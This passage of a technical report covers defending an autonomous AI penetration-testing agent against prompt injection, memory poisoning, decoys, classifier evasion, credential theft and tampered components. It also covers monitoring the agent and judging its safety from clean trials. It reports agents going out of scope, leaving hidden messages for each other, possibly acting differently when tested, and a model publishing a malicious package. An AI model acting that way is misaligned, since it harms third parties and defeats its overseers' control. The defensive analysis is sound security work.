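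Validators check only the claims an agent makes, so they cannot catch false evidence that leads it to make none. False evidence also makes clean retests less reassuring. In the risk score example, the retest had a 90% chance of finding the refunds flaw, and a clean result lowered the flaw's probability from 0.90 to 0.47. If there is also a 10% chance that an intruder is making every retest look clean, the retest's chance of finding the flaw falls to 81%, and a clean result lowers the flaw's probability only to 0.63.

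### Decoys

Defenders also mislead attacking agents. A *honeypot* is a decoy system with no real use, so any contact with it is suspicious. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) traces honeypots for AI attackers to late 2024, when researchers put prompt injections in decoys to make attacking agents reveal or sabotage themselves. It notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such injections. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a later set of decoys and traps that mostly work without injections and reportedly protected all eleven practice machines in a test.

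More elaborate decoys respond to what the agent does. *AgentTrap* (2026) adapts a honeypot's replies to the agent's behaviour. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a program identifies an attacker and sends all the attacker's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. In one set of experiments with this system, attackers compromised no real target, and every confirmed exploit was on the copy.

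That result is good for a defender but would be awkward for an authorised tester. If the payments company used such a system and it classified the nightly agent as an attacker, the agent would collect real receipts from the wrong machine, and the validators would accept them. The company's network team would have to exempt the agent and check that the exemption works.

Position matters a great deal. In a single run against each version of Ghifiardi's first set of decoys, the agent ignored all of them, because a real leaked key was available and led straight to the protected records. Ghifiardi then removed the leak and tested three versions of the system with a different small model:

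| Version | Runs in which the agent stole the records | Runs in which the system cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced with a fake key that triggers an alarm | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak prevented the theft, and the fake key added a way to detect attempts. The two models were much smaller than those in commercial agents, so the exact rates may not apply to those agents. But the results suggest that an attacker is more likely to mislead the payments company's agent by altering a page it has to read than by adding one it can skip.

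Decoys can also fool legitimate agents. In a later trial, an agent with a valid key in its instructions found the fake one, used it instead, and lost its access. In another trial, a legitimate agent running on a different model saw the fake key but did not use it. The payments company's agent is supposed to try passwords it finds, so it will probably set off the company's own alarms. The mediator could hold a list of decoys and warn the security team when the agent uses one. The model should not see this list, or the company will not learn whether its decoys would fool an attacker.

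Prompts can teach agents to recognise decoys, known as honeypots. Cordeiro and colleagues ran two versions of a testing agent that differed only in their prompts. The version without information about honeypots identified 19% of them, and the version told their typical signs identified 97%. Both encountered nearly the same signs, but only the informed version interpreted them as deception. It mistook a real service for a honeypot in 0.7% of cases.

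An operator might therefore tell its agent to skip suspected decoys to save time. At a 0.7% error rate, the agent would skip about three of the payments company's 390 real hosts. An intruder could also make a real server look like a honeypot so that the agent skips it. The harness should record a suspected decoy as untested until a person confirms what it is.

### Separating reading from acting

Besides denying tools to the component that reads untrusted text, Noumi and colleagues would deny it network access and let it pass on its results only as marked data. The payments company could make this stricter with a fixed form. A reading model would receive the refunds page and fill in these fields:

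- type of page, from a list of ten
- software version, in digits and dots
- login form present, yes or no
- links worth following, by number.

The harness would reject any entry the form doesn't allow and look up the address of each numbered link itself. The planning model would see only the completed form, and no field would accept a sentence, so a planted command could not reach the model. Adding a field for "other comments" would let the command through.

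This design also saves space in the planning model's context. In Noumi and colleagues' example, the model began to lose its earliest results in the seventh phase of work. It could hold results from 125 phases if each passed on only a structured summary of 1,500 tokens. The figure of 125 is calculated from assumed sizes and does not measure how well the separation stops attacks.

Separation can lose detail, because an unusual flaw may not fit any field in the form, and a form with a field for every possible flaw would be long and hard to maintain. The harness also needs an extra model call for each reply. Separation protects much better against redirection than against false evidence, because a hostile page can still mislead the reading model into giving a false answer, such as "no login form".

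CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds a record of where data came from. It works roughly like this:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request, which it can trust, and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material and returns values for the program to use.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may receive it.
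4. Before each tool call, the software checks those labels against fixed rules.

Text on a page cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model finished writing the program without seeing the page. The labels also restrict how the permitted steps can use values. At the payments company, a password from a configuration file could carry the label "found on refunds server 3". The harness could then send the password back to that server but hold any attempt to use it elsewhere, as the specification already requires.

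A testing agent is useful because it changes its plan after each result. If it had to write the whole plan before reading anything, it would work much like a scanner. The company could let it write a new plan after each completed form, but a false value on the form could influence the next plan. Nearly everything the agent learns comes from a target, so a rule against using values from targets would stop the test. Engineers would instead have to write narrower rules for each tool and keep them up to date.

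### Classifiers and attackers who adapt

A classifier is easier to add to an existing agent. *RAISED* (2026) describes using Prompt Guard 2, a small model from Meta, to score each tool reply. If the model classifies a reply as an injection, the harness replaces the whole reply with a short notice. The drawback is an extra check after every tool call.

Such classifiers can score well on a fixed set of examples. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites one with 98.5% accuracy and a false alarm rate of 0.5% on 465 examples. If the payments company's agent reads 1,000 harmless replies a night, a classifier with that false alarm rate would remove five of them. The actual number would probably be higher, because security tests produce many replies that resemble attacks.

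Removing a whole reply also lets an attacker hide a weakness. An intruder could add an obvious injection to a vulnerable page so that the classifier withholds the page and the agent never sees the flaw. The harness should record such a page as "could not be judged" and alert a person. If the company's own server contains text addressed to an AI agent, that text is itself a finding because somebody put it there.

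Tests with fixed examples also reveal little about how a defence would hold up against an attacker who rewords a failed attempt. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning added pattern checks, limits on the scripts that the agent could write, and an AI-based check, and none of their 140 attacks then succeeded. But they used the same 14 variants that had got past CAI's earlier protections. They did not try new ones designed to beat the new checks, and they themselves call the defence fragile.

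Defences have done worse in tests with adaptive attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injection. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds based on the defender's responses. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups in which a model held secrets, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each leaked all their secrets, Gemini and GPT within ten rounds.

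One defence in that test, ordinary code that checked the model's output before the user received it, let no secret out in 15,000 attacks. The payments company could similarly search outgoing requests for known passwords and keys. The harness would have to add each password that the agent discovers during the night to the search list. The check would not stop a harmful command that contains no secret.

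An agent that runs every night gives an attacker many chances to adapt. If a classifier stops 98% of injections and an attacker plants 50 with different wording, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through, assuming the attempts are independent. The attacker could improve those odds by watching which links the agent follows after each attempt and revising the next one. Attackers can also automate this work, as *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) does with groups of agents. A classifier is still worth having because it stops careless attempts and alerts the operator, but the company should set its other limits as if the classifier were not there.

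### Memory and messages between agents

An injection's effect usually ends with the run, but a false note in the agent's memory can affect every later run. Suppose a customer's refund text states that server 3 is a practice copy that needs no tests, and the agent saves this as a fact. It may then skip the server for months, even after someone deletes the original text. T Y and Nath cite studies in which attackers planted false memories just by sending an agent ordinary queries, and others in which a few false passages in a reference collection were enough to control an agent's answers.

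The simplest defence is to erase the agent's memory after each run. The agent then has to rediscover everything on the next run, and Deng and colleagues' failed runs show how much losing information already harms agents' performance. As a compromise, the harness can keep only facts that have passed a validator, each with its source, date and expiry, and discard the model's own notes. T Y and Nath describe tools that watch for abnormal changes to memory or check retrieved documents, but they consider such protection immature.

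Erasing the agent's memory doesn't help if the hostile text is still on the page, because the agent will read it again. The harness should keep a list of suspicious pages outside the agent's memory. Erasing memory also doesn't stop agents from leaving messages for each other in places the operator does not control, as one agent did in AISI's July test.

Hostile content can also spread between agents that work together. A sub-agent that has read a hostile page may send its conclusions to a coordinating agent, which may trust them because they come from another agent in the system. T Y and Nath considered 10 of the 11 multi-agent designs in their survey highly exposed to this. They also cite research in which a malicious input spread exponentially from agent to agent.

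They recommend signing messages so that an outsider cannot pose as one of the agents. A signature identifies the sender, but a hostile page may still have influenced the message. The payments company should therefore treat messages from any agent that reads target content as untrusted, like the content itself, and accept them only as completed forms.

T Y and Nath warn that a defence against one category of attack may not work against another. For example, a check on memory does nothing against a series of tool calls that are each harmless but cause harm together.

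### Harm that stays within scope

Even if every defence against redirection works, a deceived agent can do damage with its permitted actions, as the file deletions in Leong's experiment showed. At the payments company, text on a page might lead the agent to open a link that deletes a refund record, or to request a busy server's slowest pages all night.

The agent might also disable the company's own defences. Cordeiro and colleagues found that one malformed request could stop a honeypot that imitates an industrial controller. Its network ports still appeared open, its own log showed nothing, and it did not recover until somebody restarted it. An agent that treated a decoy like any other target could unknowingly leave the company without an alarm.

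A missed flaw is harder to notice than damage, because it leaves no refused action or failed service to investigate. The payments company has an advantage over an outside attacker because it owns most of the servers and does not have to rely on their web replies. It can compare the agent's results with the software version installed on the machine, the database's log of commands, and the settings in the latest backup. An intruder with full control of a server could falsify the first two, but would find it harder to change a backup on another system. If the backup contains the vulnerable version, nobody has recorded an update, and the agent reports that the flaw is gone, an engineer should examine the server for a possible break-in.

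## Protecting credentials, software and access

A hostile page can influence the agent only through what the model reads. An attacker who copies the agent's keys or takes over its machine can bypass the model, and an employee authorized to instruct the agent doesn't need to trick it.

### What a thief would gain

This ranking for the payments company weighs how much harm each item would allow against how quickly the company could make it useless:

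| Rank | What the thief takes | What it allows | How the company makes it useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The store of unrepaired weaknesses and their receipts | Entry by routes that the agent has already proved | Repair every weakness |
| 2 | Working credentials, including passwords the agent has found | Logging in as a trusted program | Change each password and update the programs that use it |
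| 3 | Network reach | Attacks on 390 hosts from inside the network | Disconnect the agent's machine |
| 4 | Attack tools | A little saved time | It can't, but most of them are public anyway |

If 60 weaknesses are open and engineers repair five a day, a stolen list of them stays useful for 12 working days. The company can cancel a stolen password much faster, provided it notices the theft. Protecting credentials would still come first for an operator whose agent holds an administrator's password to every server.

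These items are more useful to an attacker in combination. A list of flaws in internal servers is of little use outside the network, but an attacker who also controls the agent's machine can use it immediately. The harness should therefore give the agent only the earlier findings about the servers it is testing that night.

A thief could also use the agent to attack other organisations, as T Y and Nath warn, and those attacks would appear to come from the payments company.

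### A procedure for credentials

People often start an agent with their own login or a key that never expires, because this gets it working quickly. NIST's *Back to the Future* explains that if an engineer and an agent share an account, nobody can be sure which of them acted. It also explains that an API key, a secret string that a program sends with its requests, works for anyone who copies it, and that such keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs.

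The payments company could handle credentials like this:

1. Give each agent its own identity, tied to the team that runs it. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, suggest SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs.
2. Grant rights for one task. A token for reading the refunds login page should name that server, so that the mail server rejects it.
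3. Make keys expire in minutes. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, generally recommend a limit of one hour for access tokens, and suggest considering single-use tokens for high-risk applications.
4. Tie each key to a machine. The agent's machine proves with every request that it holds a second, private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.
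5. Keep passwords in a broker, described below, that uses them on the agent's behalf.
6. Clean up after each run. The harness cancels the agent's rights, and the owners change any password that the agent found.

The second step is the hardest, because nobody knows in advance what the agent will need. Booth and colleagues leave this as an open question. The payments company could give the agent permission to read at the start of each task, then issue another token whenever the mediator or a reviewer approves a new step. NIST mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to the OAuth authorisation standard that allows permissions this detailed.

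### The secrets broker

A *secrets broker* is a program that uses a password for the agent without showing it to the model. Suppose the agent wants to sign in to refunds server 3 with a test account:

1. The model proposes "sign in to refunds server 3 as test account A". It knows the account's label but not the password.
2. The mediator checks the proposal.
3. The broker fetches the password from an encrypted store, adds it to the request, and sends it to the address that the mediator approved.
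4. The broker removes the password and any session key from the server's reply.
5. The model receives the rest of the reply, with a label for the session.

Injected instructions cannot make a model reveal a password it has never received. Passwords that the agent discovers are harder to hide from its models because they appear in the text the agent reads. With the fixed form from the previous section, the reading model could output "password present", and the harness could move the password to the broker under a label such as "password 7". The planning model would then use that label in its requests. Harness code that searches for passwords would still miss some in unusual formats.

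The broker also needs protection, since it can reach every password. Project Navi LLC proposes putting an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner in three separate containers. The design is meant for agents that write software, but it would suit a testing agent too.

An attacker who controls the agent can still ask the broker to sign in on their behalf. Aikido lists this kind of problem, known as a confused deputy, among the ways agents misuse privileges. The broker should act only on requests that the mediator has approved, and send each password only to the server it belongs to. The attacker then can't use the passwords after losing control of the agent.

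A company that buys an agent can only use the credential options the agent supports. AWS accepts either a fixed username and password, held in its secrets store, or a small program that supplies credentials. The payments company could write that program so that it creates a new test password for every run.

### A 90-day key and a 15-minute key

Suppose a thief copies a key at a random moment in its life:

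| | 90-day key | 15-minute key |
|---|---|---|
| Average time left | 45 days | 7.5 minutes |
| Chance that it still works a day later | 99% | 0% |
| Longest it could work if servers never learn of its cancellation | 90 days | 15 minutes |
| Keys needed for 90 six-hour nights | 1 | 2,160 |

The third row matters because many servers check a token's signature and expiry date without asking the issuer whether the token is still valid. Galluzzo and Regenscheid acknowledge that such systems cannot always cancel a token everywhere immediately. A short lifetime limits the damage even when cancellation fails.

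A short life does not help in several other cases:

- A thief who stays on the agent's machine can take each new key as it arrives.
- At 10 requests a second, an automated attack can make 9,000 requests in 15 minutes.
- Expiry does not recover copied data or remove an account that the thief has created.
- A password found on a server may work for years.

The thief may also steal the credential used to obtain short-lived keys. Many systems give a program a longer-lived *refresh token*, which it exchanges for these keys, called access tokens. For refresh tokens that programs use, Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend extra controls such as detecting compromise and accepting requests only from registered devices.

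The key that signs the tokens is even more valuable, because its holder can create new tokens. Their draft requires hardware protection for signing keys in all but the lowest-risk federal systems. It recommends using such a key for at most 30 days if a cloud provider shares it among customers, three months if it serves one customer, and a year on an organisation's own premises.

Short-lived keys also make the agent depend on the service that issues them. A tool run at the payments company can last 30 minutes, so the broker has to renew the key partway through. If the issuing service fails, testing stops within 15 minutes. A similar interruption would be serious in the refunds system, but testing can wait until the next night.

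### Separate machines and separate customers

The payments company could divide the agent among three machines:

| Machine | What it holds | What it must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Test machine | Tools, a browser and the current task's short-lived key | Keep anything after the run, or read earlier results |
| Control machine | The mediator, the specification and the broker | Run security tools or open target pages |
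| Results machine | Findings, receipts and risk scores | Let the test machine read or change what it has stored |

The private key that signs scope tokens stays with the targets' owners. If a hostile server takes over the test machine, the attacker gets the rights for one task but not the list of weaknesses. The attacker can still send false or malformed receipts to the other machines, so the programs that receive them should accept only a simple format and treat the contents as untrusted.

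According to Shah, Aikido runs each of its agents in its own sandbox, cut off from other agents and from Aikido's databases. This should limit the damage if one agent is compromised, but the account comes from the vendor and includes no independent test.

A vendor that tests many companies has more valuable data to protect. A buyer should ask whether each customer has separate storage, encryption keys, test machines and agent memory. Galluzzo and Regenscheid want a signing key made for one customer or group to be unusable elsewhere, because a key stolen through one customer's system could otherwise give access to another's.

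Agent memory is easy to overlook. If an agent saves a useful technique from one customer's test, the note may include that customer's server names, and a later run for another customer could repeat them. Where the model runs can also matter. AWS stores a customer's data in the region where the request began but may process prompts and results in another, so a company that must keep data in one country should check before it signs up.

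### Tampered components

Someone may tamper with the agent's software before it reaches the company. The main components need different checks:

| Component | What tampering could do | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| Software package | Run an attacker's code on the test machine | Install it from an internal copy whose digital fingerprint matches the approved version |
| Tool description | Give the model a hidden instruction | Store the approved text and block the tool if the text changes |
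| Connector | Copy data that passes through it, or return false results | Keep a fixed list of connectors, each with its own limited key |
| Model update | Change what the agent tries or overlooks | Request an exact version and test the next one before switching |

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and use outside tools. An MCP server provides the tools along with descriptions that the model reads, and those descriptions can influence the model much as a prompt does. The server's operator may be able to change the server after the company has approved it. According to Booth and colleagues, MCP uses OAuth to control access. However, permission to connect to a server doesn't prove that its tool descriptions are accurate.

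OWASP (2025) includes supply-chain weaknesses in its ten main risks for agents. It cites an exploit involving GitHub's MCP connector as evidence that components an agent loads during a run are easy to poison. The payments company could reduce this risk by loading every connector from its approved list before the run starts and refusing additions until the run ends.

In 2026, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 systems installed it. PyPI removed the package within an hour, so a rule against installing anything less than a week old would have protected those systems. A list of approved packages would also have protected them.

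Some of the systems that installed it were security scanners. A scanner that examines unknown packages cannot follow either rule, so it should open them on a machine with no credentials that work elsewhere and no route to outside addresses. The same applies to a testing agent that tries out tools it finds online.

A matching fingerprint proves only that a file has not changed since somebody approved it, so a file that was harmful from the start will still pass. A week's wait also delays urgent security fixes, so an engineer needs a way to approve exceptions.

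The company cannot take a fingerprint of a model that runs on the provider's computers, so it has to rely on the provider to announce changes and keep old versions available. OWASP's standard for autonomous penetration testing requires tracking model changes, telling customers about updates that affect behaviour, and retesting safety controls after the platform changes. Retesting can catch an ordinary change in behaviour, but it would probably miss a hidden fault that only one particular phrase triggers.

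### Misuse by employees and customers

An employee who can set the agent's targets could send it to a former employer's website or to the server that holds colleagues' salaries. The payments company already requires the target's owner and the security manager to agree before anyone adds a target. The mediator can enforce this by requiring two signatures, made with keys that different people hold.

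Changes to the asset list, the mediator's code and the list of people who may sign also have to require two signatures, because an administrator who could change any of these alone could get around the rule. One person should still be able to narrow the scope or stop the agent. Two employees acting together can defeat the rule. A careless second signer weakens it, so the signing screen should show who owns the address according to the network team's records.

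An employee can also do harm without changing the scope, by copying the list of weaknesses or marking one as repaired when it isn't. The company can show each reviewer only the findings for their own cases, record every time someone opens a finding, and close a finding only after a retest.

Vendors also face customers who claim systems they do not own. AWS asks customers to prove ownership by placing a text in the domain's DNS records or at a web address. This stops customers who have no control over the target, but the DNS option is stronger. An intruder who has broken into a web server may be able to publish the text there, whereas changing DNS records usually requires access to a separate account. A vendor could therefore require the DNS check for live systems and repeat it before each run in case the domain has changed hands.

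Neither check shows who the customer is, so the vendor also needs a contract with an identified company. AWS also monitors attempts to reach addresses outside the targets. If it detects abuse, such as an unauthorised test of someone else's system, it ends every test running in the account.

### Model filters and vetted access

The developer of the underlying model can refuse to help with an attack whoever runs the harness. But a request from the payments company's agent may look the same as one from a criminal. Suppose that a developer receives 10,000 requests to attack systems, of which 100 come from criminals:

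| Filter | Criminal requests refused | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: refuses 95% of criminal and 10% of legitimate requests | 95 | 990 |
| Looser: refuses 80% of criminal and 2% of legitimate requests | 80 | 198 |

The strict filter stops 15 more criminal requests but also refuses 792 more legitimate ones, or about 53 for each additional criminal request stopped. If each wrongful refusal costs a tester $40, the strict filter is worth having when stopping a criminal request prevents more than about $2,100 of harm on average. A serious intrusion can cost far more than that, but a refused criminal may reword the request or use another model, and then the refusal prevents very little harm.

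Refusals also hinder legitimate testers. If an attack path takes 20 requests and refusals are independent, the payments company's agent would complete the path without a refusal 67% of the time under the looser filter and 12% of the time under the strict one. Unfinished tests would leave unexamined weaknesses that a criminal with an unfiltered model could still find.

*Vetted access* avoids some of this conflict. The developer checks who a customer is and why it needs help with attacks, then relaxes the filters for that account. The payments company could support its application with the signed specification and the owners' consent. An independent researcher or a small firm may have more trouble proving a legitimate purpose, even if the work is just as useful.

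Vetting the company does not reveal whether an employee or a thief is using its account. Anyone who stole the account's key would gain access to a capable model with fewer restrictions, and the developer's records would attribute the thief's activity to the payments company. The company should keep this key in the broker, ask the developer to accept it only from the harness's address, and set a spending limit.

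### What OWASP and NIST leave to the operator

| Concern | OWASP | NIST | What the payments company must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities and keys | Requires governance of credentials and secrets throughout their life | Recommends existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE | Set the 15-minute limit, run the broker and replace discovered passwords |
| Separation | Requires a secure sandbox and covers isolation between customers | Has drafted rules for protecting and limiting signing keys | Decide what each machine may read |
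| Tampered components | Requires evidence of the platform's integrity and tracking of model changes | Plans security controls for agents | Approve each package, description and connector |
| Misuse | Requires a record of who may authorise what | Asks how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation | Collect two signatures and verify ownership |

OWASP's testing standard has 173 requirements in three tiers. The 72 in Tier 1 concern keeping the agent in scope, stopping it immediately and providing an audit trail. The requirements on credentials, the sandbox, the platform's integrity and model changes start at Tier 2, so a vendor could meet Tier 1 without meeting any of them. Because OWASP also lets vendors assess themselves, a buyer should ask for evidence that the vendor meets each of these Tier 2 requirements.

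NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. Booth and colleagues name security agents as a possible use case and note that the sensitive data these agents handle adds risk, but their paper mainly asks for advice. NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, was still inviting comments on *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* in November 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a September executive order requires US agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

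NIST is also planning *overlays*, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists one for single agents and one for groups of agents. By early December 2026, NIST had released a concept paper for the series and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's time limits are more concrete, but they come from a draft written for federal agencies and cloud providers, so the payments company would be adopting them voluntarily.

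## Testing, monitoring and stopping the agent

The payments company now has a written scope, a mediator, validators, escalation rules and a secrets broker. Any of these may contain a mistake, so the company should test them on an isolated copy of its network before the agent touches a live server.

### Tests to pass before live use

The mediator, the token check and the log are ordinary software and should behave the same way every time. An engineer can test the mediator without the model by sending it a forbidden request directly, and a single wrong answer is reason enough to reject the build. The model's behaviour varies from run to run, so its tests must be repeated many times to measure a failure rate.

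For both kinds of test, the company can put a server on the isolated copy, outside the scope, to stand in for the partner bank. The server only records who contacts it.

| Test | What the engineer does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope redirect | Makes a permitted page redirect to the recording server | The server receives nothing, and the log contains a refusal |
| Disguised address | Writes the server's address in unusual number formats, adds text before the host name, and changes a permitted name's DNS answer during the run | The mediator refuses every version |
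| Expired or altered token | Changes one field at a time, signs with the wrong key, reuses an old token, and lets one expire | No tool starts |
| Main target outside the token | Starts a run against the recording server with a token for the refunds servers | The run ends before it sends anything |
| Planted instructions | Hides commands in a page, an error message, a file and a tool's output | No forbidden action runs and no planted secret leaves, in any trial |
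| Fabricated evidence | Submits a convincing transcript that matches no logged action | The finding never becomes confirmed |
| Cases for escalation | Sets off each fixed trigger, describing the action in several ways | The mediator holds the action every time, and drops it if nobody answers by the deadline |
| Altered log | Removes, changes and reorders records, swaps a receipt or token, cuts off the end, and rebuilds the whole log | The checking program detects every change |

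The harness passes the test with planted instructions if it blocks every forbidden action the model proposes. The company should still record how often the model proposes such actions, because if it often follows planted instructions, safety depends heavily on the mediator having no bugs.

A mediator that refused every request would pass most of these tests, so the engineer also needs to check that a permitted scan runs, that a validator confirms a real planted flaw, and that an approved action goes ahead. A broken recording server would also record nothing, so the engineer needs to switch off the mediator and firewall on the isolated copy and check that the same redirect reaches the server.

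### The NeuroSploit results

NeuroSploit is the open-source harness that *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* studies. In September 2026, its developer, who is also the paper's author, ran some of these tests on one fixed version of the code:

| Case | Required result | Observed result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid token | Accept | Accepted |
| Altered token | Refuse | Refused |
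| Token signed with the wrong key | Refuse | Refused |
| Expired token | Refuse | Marked as expired |
| Extra host in the local settings, outside the token | Remove from scope | Removed |
| Main target outside the token | Refuse | Probed |

The token check correctly shortened the list of hosts that the agents could test. But the harness did not check the run's main target against that list before starting. It probed the target and logged the start of the run as "allow", so someone who monitored the log only for refusals would have seen nothing wrong.

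The same version passed all 312 of its unit tests, including 27 for the token and scope. Unit tests check small pieces of code separately, and the gap appeared only when the author ran the whole program. An operator should therefore ask for tests of complete runs as well as unit tests.

The log tests detected altered, removed or reordered records. Protection against an attacker who rebuilds the entire log was designed but not built. The author, who disclosed developing NeuroSploit as a competing interest, scored it as partial on both authorisation and logging. Publishing a failure of their own system makes the account more credible, but nobody independent has repeated the tests. The six published token results also don't cover redirects, DNS changes or disguised addresses.

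No run has yet shown all the paper's controls working together. An earlier run against a practice website produced 27 findings, but had neither a token nor an audit log. The paper proposes tests on at least three to five vulnerable applications, with three or more runs on each. Some runs would remove one control at a time to measure how much each contributes.

### What clean trials prove

Suppose the company runs 300 trials of the model on the isolated copy and sees no violation. If each trial has the same chance p of a violation and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)^300. The largest p that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time solves

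(1 − p)^300 = 0.05,

which gives p = 0.99%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for surgeons to estimate the risk of a complication they have not yet seen. If it has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that operate computer networks, uses this rule to set its sample size at a few hundred runs per condition.

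A limit of 1% may still be too high. If each trial represents one night's work, a 1% rate would give a 97% chance of at least one violation in a year. If each trial represents a single action, a 1% rate would allow ten violations in a night of 1,000 actions. Reducing the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials.

Some serious events are far too rare for 300 trials to reveal. Anthropic's July search found attacks on real organisations in 6 of 141,006 runs. At that rate, 300 trials would include such a run with a probability of only about

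300 × 6 / 141,006 = 1.3%.

A 95% chance of seeing one would take about 70,000 trials.

That calculation assumes that the runs were alike, but they were not. Four of the six involved the same exercise, in which the fictional target had a real company's name. The risk was probably much higher in that exercise than in most of the others, so the overall rate is probably too low for that exercise and too high for most of the others. In AISI's July test, unsanctioned actions occurred in 8% of the 122 runs, but the rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such action in a combined 44 runs. Even if those 44 runs were alike and independent, that result would be consistent with a true rate of almost 7%.

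Repeating the same trial adds less evidence than running a different one. If the payments company's 300 trials are 30 situations repeated ten times each, and the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, the company effectively has 30 trials and an upper limit of about 10%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that AI developers count different things when they report results. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks, each attempted up to 30 times. A buyer who reads that an agent had "0% violations" should ask how many trials there were, how they differed, and whether the vendor rounded the result.

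A clean record is also stronger evidence when a bad agent would have been likely to fail. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely a clean result is under two hypotheses about an AI model. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that the payments company's agent is bad or good. The table shows how a clean result would change the probability that it is bad:

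| Violation rate if bad | Violation rate if good | Clean trials | Probability that the agent is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 44% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 520 | 7% |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 10% |

One well-designed trial can therefore provide more evidence than hundreds of routine ones. For example, the company might block every permitted route to a goal and leave an out-of-scope route open, since agents in several of the 2026 incidents went outside their scope after their tasks became impossible. It would have to estimate how often good and bad agents fail the trial by testing agents whose behaviour it already knew. If nearly all agents fail, good or bad, the trial provides little evidence about which kind the company has.

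Kaur also warns that test results carry over to real use only if the tests resemble it, and that models may behave differently when they detect a test. An agent might recognise that the customer records in the payments company's isolated copy are invented. The company can make the copy more realistic and compare the agent's proposals there with its proposals on live servers, but it cannot rule this problem out.

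### Many attempts at a chain of steps

A serious violation may take several steps, such as finding a password, reaching a second server, discovering a route to the partner bank and logging in there. Testing each step separately takes less work than waiting for the agent to complete the whole chain, but the results depend on what the agent keeps after a failure.

Suppose a chain has four steps, each with a 5% chance of success, and the agent makes 20 attempts, each at a single step. If a failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of completing the chain is about 0.01%. If it keeps every step it has completed, it needs only four successes in total, and the chance is 1.6%.

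*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has failed all ten tests at each step of a four-step chain, and calculates how many attempts it could make before its risk of completing the chain might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the answer is at least 169 attempts if every failure erases the agent's progress, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. This difference gives the payments company another reason to erase the agent's notes after each run.

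The calculation also assumes, and the tests cannot confirm, that the agent is never more likely to succeed in use than it was in the tests, whatever has happened before. A new tool or a helpful page could make several steps easier at once, and the agent might skip a step in a way nobody anticipated. When the worst outcome is a corrupted refunds ledger, the company should rely on a control that makes the action impossible and use trials to look for faults in that control.

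### Monitoring during operation

AISI's general security monitoring detected the July incident only after it had happened, so the institute is adding monitoring designed for its tests that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. Anthropic also concluded that monitoring its test logs in real time would have helped reveal the open internet connection sooner.

The payments company can do much of this with ordinary network monitoring. These limits are invented:

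| What to monitor | Expected on a normal night | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations | The firewall blocks nothing, because the mediator has already refused forbidden addresses | Cut the agent's network |
| Volumes | At most 10 requests a second to each host | Pause tests of that host |
| Refused actions | About 10 | Pause the run at 20 |
| New accounts | None | Disable the account and stop the run |
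| Data flows | Replies go to the results machine, and little else leaves | Cut the agent's network |
| The monitor itself | A signal from the harness every minute | Stop the run after two missed signals |

A connection blocked by the firewall is more worrying than a request refused by the mediator, because it means the mediator either approved a forbidden address or was bypassed. Some tools contact their makers' servers to check for updates, so engineers should turn off these checks beforehand. Otherwise the checks will set off the same alarm, and people will soon start to ignore it.

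The limit of 20 refusals is a compromise. If refusals were independent and averaged 10 a night, there would be 20 or more by chance about once a year. Real refusals come in groups, because an agent that misunderstands one address may try it repeatedly. False alarms would therefore be more frequent, but an alarm usually means losing only the rest of a night's testing.

Automatic blocking is necessary because people react too slowly. If the duty engineer takes 15 minutes to respond, the agent will complete about 40 more actions in that time. The monitor should run on a separate machine and use network records instead of the agent's explanations. It should also check combinations of actions, and raise an alarm when, for example, a new account is followed by a file upload, even if both actions are minor.

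Network monitoring still misses harm the agent does within scope, so the company also needs alarms on the refunds database, such as one for any deletion by the agent's test accounts.

### Logs that reveal changes

After an incident, the company has to find out what the agent did, and an attacker or a careless employee may have changed the log. *From Capability to Assurance* recommends a *hash chain*. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of some text, and changing even one character gives a different hash. Each record's hash covers both the record and the previous hash:

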